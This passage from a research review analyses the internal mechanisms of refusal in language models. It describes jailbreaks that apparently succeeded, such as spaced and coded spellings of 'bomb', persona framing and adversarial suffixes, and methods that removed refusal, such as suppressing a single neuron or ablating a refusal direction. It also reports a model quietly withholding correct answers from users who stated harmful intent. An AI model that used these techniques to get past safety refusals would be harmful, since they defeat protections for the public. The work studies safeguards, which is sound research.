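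Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four chat models that judged whether statements were true. Of 81 units downstream of the main signal, 68 responded to it reliably, and 52 of those worked against it. Lines fitted to the results at three strengths also predicted the results at strengths in between, which wouldn't happen if the units switched on suddenly. Nobody seems to have run the same test on refusal. Prakash and colleagues' inactive features don't fit this account neatly, because a feature at zero isn't opposing anything. But an SAE also sets weak readings to zero, so it could hide some opposition. With either mechanism, removing the main unit makes its contribution look smaller than it was.

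Redundancy may also extend across layers. A July 2026 replication of Arditi and colleagues' experiment on Llama-3.1-8B computed a separate refusal direction for every layer and removed each one at its own layer. This stopped nearly all refusals, even when the procedure skipped layer 12, which had the most effective direction. The author concluded that refusal is spread redundantly across layers and that no single layer is necessary. The claim of redundancy needs more support, because anything layer 12 adds passes straight to layer 13, where the experiment removes a direction that is probably very similar. A refusal signal written only at layer 12 could therefore have given the same result.

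*SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) describes the reverse experiment, in which researchers held refusal features at high values so that a model refused requests it had been answering. They could then restore the answers without lowering those features, because enough information remained in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. In a second set of prompts, this worked in all 43 cases. A model can therefore answer a request even when its refusal features are high, and a diagnosis that considers only SAE features may miss the activity that determined whether the model refused.

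### Fifty neurons and a stock phrase

An MLP neuron multiplies a fixed vector by its current activity and adds the result to the residual stream. Neurons are part of the model itself, so studying them avoids the problem that an SAE leaves out parts of an activation.

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, identified 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B, out of 350,208, that strongly affect how its refusals begin. They compared each neuron's activity on a harmful prompt with its activity on a slightly altered version that weakens the refusal, and scored the neuron as

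importance = c × Δa,

where Δa is the change in activity and c is how strongly the neuron's output favours words that open a refusal over words that open a compliant reply. All 50 neurons are in layers 29 to 35 of a 36-layer model.

Setting these neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for refusal openings by 64%, while removing 50 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. To test whether the neurons' activity was sufficient to cause refusal, the researchers copied it from a harmful prompt into six harmless ones, and the model refused all six.

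Liu and colleagues removed the neurons and gave the model 520 harmful requests. In 57% of cases, the model replaced its stock refusal with a warning. Asked for a hacking tutorial, for example, it no longer said that it was unable to assist, but it still called hacking "illegal and unethical" and described the legal consequences. This is still a refusal, because the model didn't do what the user asked. Only three replies counted as harmful compliance, and each included a disclaimer.

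The paper concludes that the neurons control which form a refusal takes, not whether the model refuses. This is mostly convincing, although another 18% of replies were unclear, and some of these began the requested story or article. The paper also reports that removing the same neurons turned 12 of 14 refusals into compliance on a smaller set of prompts. That rate is much higher than the 3 in 520, possibly because the smaller test used replies of at most 60 tokens and probably counted any reply without a refusal phrase as compliance.

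So these neurons appear to carry the wording of the refusal and little of the reason for it. If they carried the model's recognition of harm, removing them should have stopped the warnings, but the model still gave warnings after 500 neurons were removed. The scoring formula also makes this outcome more likely. A neuron that detects harm and passes the information to later layers, without itself promoting a word like "Sorry", has c = 0 and scores zero however strongly it responds, so the method could hardly have found it.

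Removing the corresponding neurons reduced the preference for refusal openings by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B but had no effect in Gemma-2-9B.

Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, found a similar gap between the wording of replies and their substance. In eight chat models, they removed the 0.1% of MLP neurons whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. Refusals, which they counted by keywords, fell by more than half in six of the models. But the harmfulness of the replies, as scored by a language model, rose by an average of only 6% in the Llama models and 31% in the Qwen models. Many of the replies that lost their refusal phrases were probably still unhelpful to someone seeking harm. The removed neurons also sit mainly in the last tenth of the layers.

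### Neurons earlier in the network

Neurons nearer the middle of the network have a larger effect on whether the model answers. Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, found that suppressing one such neuron in each of seven models, including Qwen3-4B, led the models to answer most harmful test requests. In Qwen3-4B, this neuron lies well before the 50 that Liu and colleagues identified, which suggests that the decision to refuse and the wording of the refusal depend partly on different parts of the network.

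"Sufficient" in the title means that suppressing the neuron is enough to stop refusals, not that activating it is enough to cause them. The experiment also doesn't quite test whether the neuron is necessary for refusal, because the researchers held it at a value opposite in sign to its usual value on harmful prompts and several times as large. The model might still have refused if they had only silenced the neuron. In Qwen3-14B, suppressing any one of three different neurons stopped refusals. The model may need all three, or a strong push from one may outweigh the other two.

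Some evidence suggests that these neurons respond to harm and not just to alarming words. In Llama-3.1-8B, the neuron did not activate when the prompt asked where to find a murder of crows. A single prompt is weak evidence, but the neuron also separated XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts with an AUROC of 0.97. At the best cut-off, it identified 95% of the unsafe prompts, and its precision implies that it also flagged about 34 of the 250 safe ones.

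Those 34 prompts would be the most useful for diagnosis, but Kazemi and colleagues don't report whether the model refused them. If the model did refuse them, but answered once the neuron's activation was reduced to its usual level on harmless prompts, the neuron would be a plausible step in those mistaken refusals. Even then, the result wouldn't show whether the neuron was passing on a judgement of harm or the effect of a word. In the base versions of three smaller Qwen models, the corresponding neuron responded directly to words such as "bomb" in the prompt, so this neuron may have begun as something close to a word detector.

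Results from ordinary chats may not carry over to AI agents. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares conversational requests with requests that involve tools, and finds that partly different neurons contribute to the model's representation of harm. With tools, this representation must be stronger before the model refuses, and refusal then rises sharply, whereas in conversation refusal changes much less with the strength of the representation.

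### How far to trust a label

Researchers need to know what a unit represents before they can say that it carries harm recognition. Feature labels usually come from a language model that summarises the passages on which a feature is most active. Most of the features that Prakash and colleagues found critical to refusal had labels about programming or punctuation, and only some had labels about harm or violence. These labels are based on general text, which probably contains few chat templates, so they may miss what a feature does at the post-instruction tokens.

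Prakash and colleagues also asked three people to assign harm categories to a sample of Llama features, using the labels and the most active examples. In only 13.42% of cases, the majority's choice matched the categories of prompts that activated the feature. This figure may understate the labels' accuracy, because even slight activity on a category's prompts counted towards that category, and people often chose "None" for features that were active on every kind of harm. Still, agreement this low makes a label alone weak evidence about a refusal. The features also depend on how the SAE was trained. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that two SAEs with different random starting points share barely 30% of their features.

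Many researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed even harder to interpret. Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Recent work is more favourable to neurons. Herring and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Arora and colleagues that 100 to 200 neurons can account for a model's behaviour on a whole task. Kazemi and colleagues argue that individual neurons are more meaningful than individual numbers in the residual stream. In their tests on Llama-3.1-8B, changing the best single number in the residual stream stopped far fewer refusals than changing the best neuron. They caution that one neuron may still respond to several concepts.

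One of these neurons, in Qwen3-14B, responds to explicit sexual material when its activation has one sign and to warnings and disclaimers when it has the other. Someone who labelled it "sexual content" would not guess that suppressing it affects refusals of many other kinds of request.

A clear label can also mislead readers about a unit's role. Ahmad and colleagues chose units that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, yet most of the units that responded to the main signal worked against it. A neuron that promotes "Sorry" could likewise be working against a refusal that other neurons produce. Better labels make it easier to choose which units to test, but researchers still need the test to learn what a unit does.

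## Tracing one refusal back through the model

Researchers can test only the features or neurons they already suspect, because a model has far too many to test them all. Tracing methods start from a single refusal and work backwards to the activity that contributed to it, so they can find causes that nobody thought to test.

Averages over many prompts can't explain a particular refusal. Suppose a feature for medical topics adds 6 points to the refusal score on half the prompts in a set and subtracts 6 on the other half. Its average contribution is zero, even though it may have determined whether the model refused any one of them. Similarly, if removing a harm feature stops 70% of a model's refusals, we can't tell from that figure whether the feature caused the model to refuse a particular question about a Python process or a particular request for a weapon.

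Goel and colleagues, for example, traced models' replies to messages about suicidal thoughts, then merged each model's traces into one graph, grouping similar features under shared concepts. A merged graph can show what commonly contributes to such replies, but not why a model refused one person's message.

### The refusal gradient

Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, looked for the early activity that feeds the refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B. They measured how far the activation at layer 15 extends along the refusal direction r, at the last token of the prompt:

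m = r · h₁₅(last)

They then calculated how m would respond to small changes in the activation at layer 5, for each token t:

g(t) = ∂m / ∂h₅(t)

This vector is the refusal gradient, the direction in which a small push at layer 5 would raise m fastest. To find out what such a push would mean, they compared the gradient with the directions of SAE features at the same layer. A feature with direction d gets the score

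score = Σ g(t) · d, summed over the prompt's tokens.

Say a prompt has two tokens, with gradients (2, −1) and (1, 0), which sum to (3, −1). A feature with direction (1, 0) scores 3, so adding 0.1 of it at each token should raise m by about 0.3. A feature with direction (0, 1) scores −1, so adding it should lower m.

Lee and colleagues wrote three requests that Gemma answers but that seemed close to being refused. The requests were for a strategy for hugging a person, help with a wet-lab experiment on a new bacterium, and a way to get a client to pay for a service. For each request, the researchers added high-scoring features one at a time at layer 5, usually at the feature's highest recorded activation.

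| Request | Features added | What the steered replies talked about |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging a person | Sexual content, sexual violence, domination | Sexually explicit material, hugging "in a harmful way", physical contact without consent |
| Wet-lab experiment | Death, infectious disease, apocalypse | Fatal infections, a dangerous pathogen, a global pandemic |
| Payment from a client | Scam, hiding, fake | Scamming people, concealing money, fraud |

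The lowest-scoring features for the hugging request included ones for social gestures, farewells and greetings, so the gradient seems to distinguish a sinister interpretation of a hug from a friendly one. Randomly chosen features had a smaller effect on m.

The researchers intervened only on the prompt's tokens, not the reply's, which makes it less likely that the features directly inserted words into the refusal. On the payment request, Gemma declined to explain how to scam people, although the request didn't ask for that. The intervention seems to have induced mistaken harm recognition, which is fairly good evidence that a harmful interpretation at an early layer can cause a refusal. As with the yoga example, the wording of a steered refusal is weak evidence of its cause, so the features' effect on m is stronger evidence than the match between their labels and the replies.

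The main weakness of a gradient for diagnosis is that it measures how much the output would change if a feature became more active, not how active the feature is. Multiplying a feature's activation by its slope estimates how much it contributes. A feature with an activation of 0 and a slope of 5 contributes nothing, while one with an activation of 4 and a slope of 2 contributes about 8, yet the refusal gradient would rank the inactive feature higher. Gemma also answered all three requests, so there was no refusal to explain. The experiment identified interpretations that could push the model into refusing, but someone diagnosing a real refusal would still need to check whether the features for any of those interpretations were active.

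Lee and colleagues acknowledge that three hand-written prompts aren't representative and that they chose layer 5 arbitrarily. Summing over tokens may also hide which word matters. They suspect the method would do worse on prompts that a model clearly refuses, because m may already be close to its maximum there. A made-up curve shows the problem. Suppose a harm feature with activation x produces

m = 20(1 − e^(−x/5)).

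When the feature's activation x is 0, the slope of m is 4. At x = 20, m is 19.6 and the slope is only about 0.07. Multiplying that slope by the activation predicts that removing the feature would lower m by 1.5, but removing it would actually lower m by 19.6. The gradient would therefore miss the main cause of a firm refusal.

### Following the signal through Qwen

One fix is to average the slope along a path from a run without the signal to the normal run. In the example, the slope averages 0.98 between x = 0 and x = 20, and 0.98 × 20 gives the correct 19.6.

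Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, used this kind of averaging to trace refusal in Qwen2.5-7B. They scored the connections between the model's attention and MLP outputs by comparing normal runs on harmful prompts with runs that had the refusal direction removed. They found that 699 of the 260,956 candidate connections were enough to rebuild 99% of the signal along the refusal direction at layer 15.

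They also tested a larger set, the 3,000 connections with the highest scores. Ablating these cut refusals from 93.8% to 20.3%. When they then restored only the component along the refusal direction at layer 15, the model regained 94% of its lost preference for refusal openings. These connections therefore affect refusal mostly through that one direction, which supports treating it as a mediator.

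Steering the model against refusal cut refusals from 98.4% to 3.1%. The search for the connections that carry this effect covered those after layer 15. When steering could act only through 8,000 selected connections, refusals still fell to 9.4%. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu caution that the connections that transmit steering may not be the ones that produce the model's ordinary refusals. This applies to steering experiments in general.

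This method improves on a plain gradient, but it doesn't explain individual refusals. The connections were selected using sets of prompts, and they have no labels linking them to a particular danger or word. The method also starts from a run without the refusal direction, so it finds what rebuilds that direction, regardless of what in the request triggered it.

### Attribution graphs and error nodes

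Attribution graphs start from a single prompt and attach meanings to the steps between the prompt and the model's output. To build them, Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs of Claude 3.5 Haiku using 30 million features. These features resemble those of an SAE, but an SAE only rewrites an activation. Because the transcoder imitates what the MLPs compute, researchers can follow how a feature in one layer affects features in later ones.

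The imitation is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add error nodes, which hold the difference between the imitation and the real activations. Error nodes keep the totals correct, but nobody can interpret them. The method also doesn't explain what determines which earlier tokens attention draws on, because it copies the real model's attention patterns for that prompt and treats them as fixed.

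Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from the prompt's tokens, earlier features and error nodes. The researchers pick a word in the reply, work backwards from it, discard minor contributors and group related features by hand. They report that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that when it works, the overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours.

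A graph describes the imitation, so it only suggests what happens in Claude. To check the graph, Lindsey and colleagues suppress groups of features in Claude. Some of these checks succeed automatically, because the intervention forces features up to a chosen layer to behave as the graph predicts. The researchers therefore rely most on changes in Claude's reply.

The choice of word to trace matters too. Claude usually opens a refusal with "I", so the graphs trace what led to that word. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) measures refusal in Llama-3.2-3B by the probability that a reply will open with "I can't". About 88% of the model's refusals open that way, but this probability separates refusals from compliance with an AUROC of only 0.764. If a model often begins other replies with the traced word, or refuses in some other way, a graph may explain the opening of the reply better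 than the refusal.

### Harmful-request features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In one of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, a user asks Claude for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which give off a toxic gas when mixed. Claude refuses, but it will write an advertisement for either product alone, so the cause of the refusal must involve the combination. The refusal probably comes from harm recognition, though a model could in principle learn to refuse that pair of words without representing the danger.

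Researchers can also use the transcoder to estimate how features influence one another across prompts in general. Lindsey and colleagues followed these connections backwards from a general "harmful request" feature and found features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in computer systems. These are mostly active on ordinary text like that used in pretraining. Harmful-request features are active on many kinds of dangerous or inappropriate request, typically when a user makes one in a chat. They are often active on the line breaks between the request and the reply, which are post-instruction tokens. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that deleting such tokens weakens refusals.

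Lindsey and colleagues suggest that models learn about separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects these to a more general representation of harmful requests, which triggers refusal. They note in support that transcoders trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. This is weak evidence about the model, because a transcoder that has seen no chats has little chance to learn chat features. Kissane and colleagues found that base models also refuse some harmful requests, so fine-tuning may partly strengthen connections that already exist.

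In the graph for a direct question about how to make a bomb, the word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. Together with the word "make", these activate features for making a bomb, which then activate harmful-request features. The harmful-request features make the model more likely to output "I", the first word of the refusal.

The team compared this with a jailbreak that hid the word in a simple code. Claude wrote out the decoded word, began to comply, and then refused at the start of its next sentence. According to the graph, Claude had assembled the word letter by letter without representing what the letters spelled. Even after writing the word, it didn't combine the idea of a bomb with the request to make one. The researchers tested this by strongly activating a "make a bomb" feature at that point, which could make Claude refuse immediately. Activating features for bombs in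 general never raised the probability of refusal above 6%.

Once Claude had restated the request in its own words, the "make a bomb" features were about 80% as active as when it was asked the question directly, but the probability of switching to a refusal was only about 5%. The activity that favoured finishing the sentence outweighed the activity that favoured refusing. So a model can represent a danger strongly and still comply, at least for a while.

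The graph treats attention patterns as fixed, so it also leaves out how they form, which is an important part of the mechanism in this case. Features that mark a new sentence seemed to help start the late refusal. When the researchers set these features to zero and kept attention fixed, Claude mostly refused more directly. When they let attention respond to the change, Claude continued to comply.

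### A refusal that did not depend on "make"

Chen and Lindsey describe the most useful case for diagnosis in the April 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes. Someone tried to jailbreak the same model by spelling "bomb" as "B O M B" and asking how to make one. Claude refused, and its reply looked much like its refusal of the direct question.

The researchers had expected this prompt to fall between the direct question and the successful jailbreak. The graph showed a familiar path from features for bombs to harmful-request features and then to the refusal. But they found no features specifically about making a bomb, and the word "make" had only a weak effect on one early harmful-request feature.

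This suggested a test. If "make" hardly contributed, replacing it with "detect" should leave the refusal in place, even though the new question is harmless. Claude did refuse the new question. It also refused a short, ordinary question about how to detect a "B O M B", so the other instructions in the failed jailbreak weren't necessary. Together with the earlier prompts, this gives a small set of matched comparisons:

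| How the prompt gives the word | Asked how to make one | Asked how to detect one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spelling | Refuses | Answers |
| Spelled as "B O M B" | Refuses | Refuses |
| Hidden in a code | Partly complies | Answers |

With the ordinary spelling, Claude's reply depends on what the user wants to do, but with the spaced spelling Claude refuses regardless, so the spelling acts as a surface cue. Further tests confirmed that the spaced spelling made Claude more likely to refuse than an ordinary question did.

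Matched prompts alone would have shown only that Claude refused the request even when it wasn't harmful. In the harmful version, the verb "make" and the spelling might each have been enough to cause a refusal, as in the toy model with two sufficient causes. The graph adds evidence that "make" contributed little to that refusal. It can't rule out a backup that would have become active without the effect of the spelling, because a graph doesn't show what inactive features would do.

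The surface cue may still have led to the refusal through a representation of harm, since harmful-request features were active in the graph. The graph doesn't show whether those features represent danger or only a resemblance to requests that Claude learned to refuse.

### Where the trail ends

The graph also didn't show what made the spaced spelling so effective. One feature for "bomb" promoted several harmful-request features, but it was more active on the ordinary question about detecting a bomb, which Claude answered, so that feature alone can't explain the refusal. When Chen and Lindsey set that feature aside and traced the early harmful-request features further back, they mostly reached error nodes.

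Suppose, using invented numbers, that Claude refuses when a harmful-request feature receives more than 5 points. On the refused request, the feature receives 10 points, with 3 from the "bomb" feature, 0.5 from "make" and 6.5 from error nodes. On the ordinary question about detection, the "bomb" feature might supply 4 points and error nodes almost none, so Claude answers. The researcher can see that the 6.5 points from error nodes are decisive and roughly where they come from, but not what they represent.

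Chen and Lindsey speculate that the spelling resembles jailbreaks that Claude learned to refuse in training. They looked for supporting evidence, such as a feature for obscured text that feeds the harmful-request features, and didn't find any. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on what researchers know about training rather than on the trace. Researchers could test it by spacing out the letters of harmless words. If Claude also became more likely to refuse questions about a "C A K E", the format alone would increase refusals. Otherwise, the effect would depend on the spelling and the topic together.

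Feature displays, which show passages that strongly activate a feature, could easily have led to the opposite diagnosis. In the published displays, some features in this graph seemed to be specifically about making bombs, because the public dataset used to create the displays had too narrow a range of examples. A reader who trusted the displays would have concluded that Claude refused because the user wanted to make a bomb.

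Chen and Lindsey had labelled the features using a different dataset, and they wrote new prompts to check the labels. One "bomb" feature reached 89% of its highest displayed activation on a phrase about making a bomb, 90% on a line of Python code defining something called "Bomb", 114% on a question about slang, and 115% on a username containing the letters. The feature evidently responds to the word in many senses, so it would be wrong to call it a detector of dangerous requests.

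### Why the refusal mentioned "creating"

When Claude refused the harmless question about detection, it wrote "I do not provide advice about creating explosives or weapons," although the user hadn't asked about creating anything. Part of that sentence also appeared in its reply to the harmful version, so a reader would probably infer that Claude had misread the question.

Chen and Lindsey traced the word "creating" separately. Its graph shows the idea of a bomb, from earlier in the conversation, combining with features for naming something that Claude refuses to do. The reply already said "I do not provide", so the sentence had to name something objectionable, and creating explosives fits that better than detecting them.

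They checked this by suppressing each group of features at ten times its normal strength. When they suppressed the features that promote the word "bomb", Claude said that it did not provide advice about identifying or detecting specific people or groups, which it does refuse to do. Claude completed the sentence with "bomb detection", which correctly describes the question, when they suppressed the refusal features instead. Both results fit the account, although interventions this strong may push a model outside its normal range.

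This is better evidence about refusal text than the yoga example, because nobody steered the model to produce the original refusal. The model gave its stated reason because it had to finish a sentence that had already begun as a refusal. This also shows that different parts of one reply can have different causes, so we need a graph for "I" to study why the refusal began and a separate graph for "creating" to study why it took that form.

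### Withheld answers

A model can also withhold help without a visible refusal. The November edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku with 129 two-option multiple-choice questions. Claude answered all of them correctly. When the researchers prefaced each question with a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

Guessing would give about 50% accuracy. If Claude had consistently identified the right answer and then chosen the other one, accuracy would have been near zero. Interference with the choice therefore seems a more likely explanation for the figure than a consistent strategy of deception, though a mixture of both could produce the same average.

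The researchers first checked whether Claude still represented the correct answer. A "correct answer" feature was more active on the correct option than on the wrong one in 93% of cases, so the information was mostly intact. The problem arose in the attention heads that normally select the correct option. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token and draws more information from tokens whose keys match the query better.

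Normally, a query for the answer matches the key of the correct option. After a statement of harmful intent, a "refuse and redirect" feature in the query also interacted negatively with harm-detection features in the keys. This lowered attention to the correct option, often below attention to the wrong one. For one typical head, the interaction between the refusal and harm-detection features was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. The "refuse and redirect" feature barely interacted directly with the "correct answer" feature.

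In a simplified version, an option's attention score is

score = match with the answer − harm × refusal activity.

Suppose the correct option has a match of 5 and a harm value of 3, the wrong option has 0 for both, and refusal activity is 2. The scores are −1 and 0, so the head favours the wrong option. If refusal activity falls to 0, the scores become 5 and 0. If refusal activity stays at 2 but the wrong option's harm value rises to 3, the scores become −1 and −6. Either change makes the head favour the correct option.

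The real model responded similarly. Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%. Making the wrong option look more harmful restored it to 81%, even though this added a signal of harm. The simple formula predicts that lowering the identified harm feature on the correct option should also help, but it didn't reliably do so. Anthropic's researchers suggest that the model may combine evidence of harm from many features and layers. They also found error components interacting with the refusal feature in ways they couldn't fully explain.

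In this experiment, the researchers knew which statement had caused the change, an advantage over most attempts to trace a refusal. The result is good evidence that the model's representation of harm and its refusal activity act together in these heads. It is less informative about whether the model recognized harm or reacted to surface cues, because a statement of harmful intent usually contains alarming words. A useful control would put the same words in a harmless statement, such as one in which the user wants to prevent the harm.

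The study also traces how attention patterns form, which the earlier graphs did not explain. The same feature seems to be involved when Claude redirects users who list medical symptoms, and when it offers a legitimate invoice template instead of a fake invoice. The base model scored 100% even with the statements of harmful intent, so the interference appeared only after post-training. However, the base model might already have contained parts of the mechanism.

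### Reading the steps as text

A reasoning model writes out some of the path from a request to a refusal in its chain of thought. Yamaguchi and colleagues split the chain of thought into sentences and kept progressively longer openings. From each opening, they had the model finish its reasoning and reply ten times, then scored the replies. If the model complied in eight of ten runs when the opening stopped just before a certain sentence, but in one of ten when the opening included it, that sentence probably settled the outcome.

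This test is simple and needs no access to activations, but ten runs can detect only large changes. The researchers also chose prompts for which the reasoning clearly determined the reply, so the method may reveal little about refusals that the prompt had already made certain. The method locates an influential sentence without showing why the model wrote it.

Other tools turn the activations themselves into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The researchers measure success as

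fraction explained = 1 − reconstruction error / variance of the activations,

so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. The remainder is a gap much like the one that error nodes fill.

The descriptions are easy to read but contain false details. One might correctly identify a text's subject as Korean history but name a source that the text never mentions. Claims are more reliable when they concern general themes or recur across neighbouring tokens. This is a serious limitation for refusals, because the diagnosis can depend on a specific detail. A description of the activity behind the "B O M B" refusal might be right about bombs and refusal but wrong about whether the user wanted to make a bomb or detect one, which the diagnosis depends on.

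Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore check descriptions with other methods. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a rigged tool that returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions, which were quick to produce, suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph, a slower method, supported this.

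Researchers can also test a description by editing it, turning the original and edited versions back into activations, and steering the model with the difference. In one experiment, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model became much more likely to give the odd number the user had asked for. The same test could work on a refusal. If a description mentions a dangerous request, a researcher could edit it to describe a harmless one and see whether the refusal disappears. Editing only the mention of an unusual spelling would test whether the spelling caused the refusal instead.

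The October edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes the J++ lens, a more direct way to read intermediate concepts. It uses averaged gradients to list the concepts a model represents at each layer, and it reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than its predecessors. Like a probe, it can suggest only that a concept was present.

The field has meanwhile moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate safety problems. Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving more tractable than fully explaining its mechanisms.

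Anthropic's new priorities include finding the root causes of individual incidents, which often depend on what a model represented when it acted. Explaining one refusal is a smaller version of this task. The company already runs monitors based on text translation, but Lindsey writes that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a main defence.

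## Whether a diagnosis predicts which jailbreaks succeed

It is fairly easy to find an internal explanation that fits a refusal one has already seen, so predicting which jailbreaks will succeed is a harder test of a diagnosis. If a model refuses a request because it represents the request as harmful, jailbreaks that hide the harm should succeed, and jailbreaks that only change the model's role should mostly fail. A researcher could record this prediction before trying any of the jailbreaks.

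Researchers often conflate three tasks when they study jailbreaks. Explaining a jailbreak means finding out, after it has worked, what it changed inside the model. Detecting one means recognizing it while the model processes the prompt, whether or not it would work. Predicting means judging beforehand whether it will work. Researchers have plausible explanations for several families of jailbreak, and they can detect some familiar families well. They have had some success at predicting which prompts will work, mostly when those prompts resemble ones they have already tried. Nobody seems to have run the full test of diagnosing why a model refuses and then predicting which untried family will succeed.

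### Three predictions and what they have to beat

A diagnosis might predict which prompt will succeed, which family will work on a particular model, or which of two models is more vulnerable. Each prediction needs its own measure and its own baseline:

| Prediction | Measure | Baseline to beat | What to hold out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which prompt will succeed | AUROC for successes against failures | The success rate of the prompt's family, or a classifier that reads only the words | Whole families |
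| Which family will work on a model | Correlation between predicted and measured success rates | Each family's success rate on other models | Families that played no part in the diagnosis |
| Which model is more vulnerable | Share of pairs of models put in the right order | The models' replies to a few test prompts | Models and families |

A jailbreak's type is a strong baseline for predicting whether it will succeed. Success rates differ so much between types that someone could often guess the outcome from the type alone, without looking at the model's activations. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) tested 25 types of jailbreak on four chat models. Even among the types they selected as effective, success rates on one model ranged from 26% to 97%.

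Success rates also depend on how researchers score the replies and how many times they try each prompt. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three open-weight models. Jailbreaks in low-resource languages, for which little training text exists, succeeded 96.0% of the time when scored by keyword matching and 2.7% of the time when scored by a stricter language-model judge. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per try has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. When Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 replies to each unchanged request, success reached 50% even with the stricter judge.

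### What each cause predicts

In the toy model, the assistant refuses when harm, cue and persona together supply at least 10 points. A jailbreak can succeed by lowering one of these inputs, and the cause of the refusal determines which one it has to lower:

| Main cause of refusals | Rewording in bland terms | Changing the role | Hiding the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface cue | Works | Fails | Works if it also hides the alarming words |
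| Persona convention | Fails | Works | Fails |
| Harm recognition | Fails if the model still sees the harm | Fails, unless the role makes harm count for less | Works |

Real jailbreak families seldom change only one input at a time. Disguising a request usually hides both its alarming words and its harm, so a successful disguise doesn't show whether the model had been reacting to the words or recognizing the harm. A disguise can also introduce a new cue, as the spaced spelling of "B O M B" did in Claude. A role change may only weaken the effect of harm on refusal, as the gate does in the toy model.

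Some jailbreaks may not lower any of the three inputs. Suppose the model refuses when

kR ≥ 10 + C,

where R is the total from the three inputs, k is the share of it that reaches the reply, and C is any extra pull towards answering. With R = 12, k = 1 and C = 0, the model refuses. If a jailbreak halves k, only 6 points arrive and the model complies. If it raises C to 5 instead, the model needs 15 points to refuse and has only 12. Both jailbreaks work whatever supplied the 12 points, so knowing the cause of the refusal doesn't help to predict them.

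To test the predictions about roles, researchers should keep the jailbreak fixed and change only the persona. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) does this with five system prompts, each giving the model a different persona. However, it generates every jailbreak against the model in its default state. Some attacks adapt their wording to the target model, so a jailbreak might do worse under another persona only because its wording was adapted to the default state.

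### What jailbreaks change inside the model

The early evidence came from separate studies of different signals. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues studied adversarial suffixes, which are strings of odd text that an optimizer finds and an attacker appends to a request. In an analysis they called preliminary, they found that the suffixes interfered with the spread of the refusal direction from one token position to the next. In the formula above, this would be a fall in k.

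Ball and colleagues looked at perceived harm. In most of their models, successful jailbreaks made the activations at the end of the instruction less similar to a harmfulness direction. But the size of the drop didn't match the success rates. The two jailbreak types that lowered the similarity most were not the most successful, while an evil-character framing succeeded on 97% of requests to Qwen1.5 14B with a fairly small drop. Ball and colleagues note that their evidence is correlational.

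Some of the measured drop in perceived harm may have been a weaker refusal signal. The researchers took their main reading at the tag that ends the instruction, where, as they point out, activity is also closely related to refusal. When they averaged over all the instruction's tokens instead, the drop was smaller in every model but one.

In 2025, Zhao and colleagues separated the harmfulness signal from the refusal signal. Jailbreak prompts generally had low refusal readings, but for some kinds of jailbreak the harmfulness reading stayed high. In those cases, the models apparently still represented the harm but complied.

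*HARC* extends this comparison to three families, using only jailbreaks that had succeeded. These are its results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Family | Harm reading at the end of the instruction | Refusal reading before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | High | Low |
| Repeated rewriting by another model | Low | High |
| Disguise as computer code | Low | Low |

The results partly fit the predictions, since persona framing left the harm reading high and disguise lowered it. Rewording also lowered it, so a reworded request may succeed because the model no longer represents the harm, not just because an alarming word is gone. Rewording is therefore a poor test for surface cues unless researchers also measure the harm reading.

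In the rewriting row, however, the model complied even though its refusal reading was high. The paper's conclusion that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction doesn't fit these attacks. Whether the model refuses may depend on more than one direction, as the probe experiments on Qwen suggested.

The analysis leaves out failed jailbreaks, so it also can't show that these readings distinguish successful jailbreaks from failed ones. Persona framings that the model refused might have had the same high harm reading. If so, the readings could describe how persona framings affect the model without explaining why a particular prompt worked.

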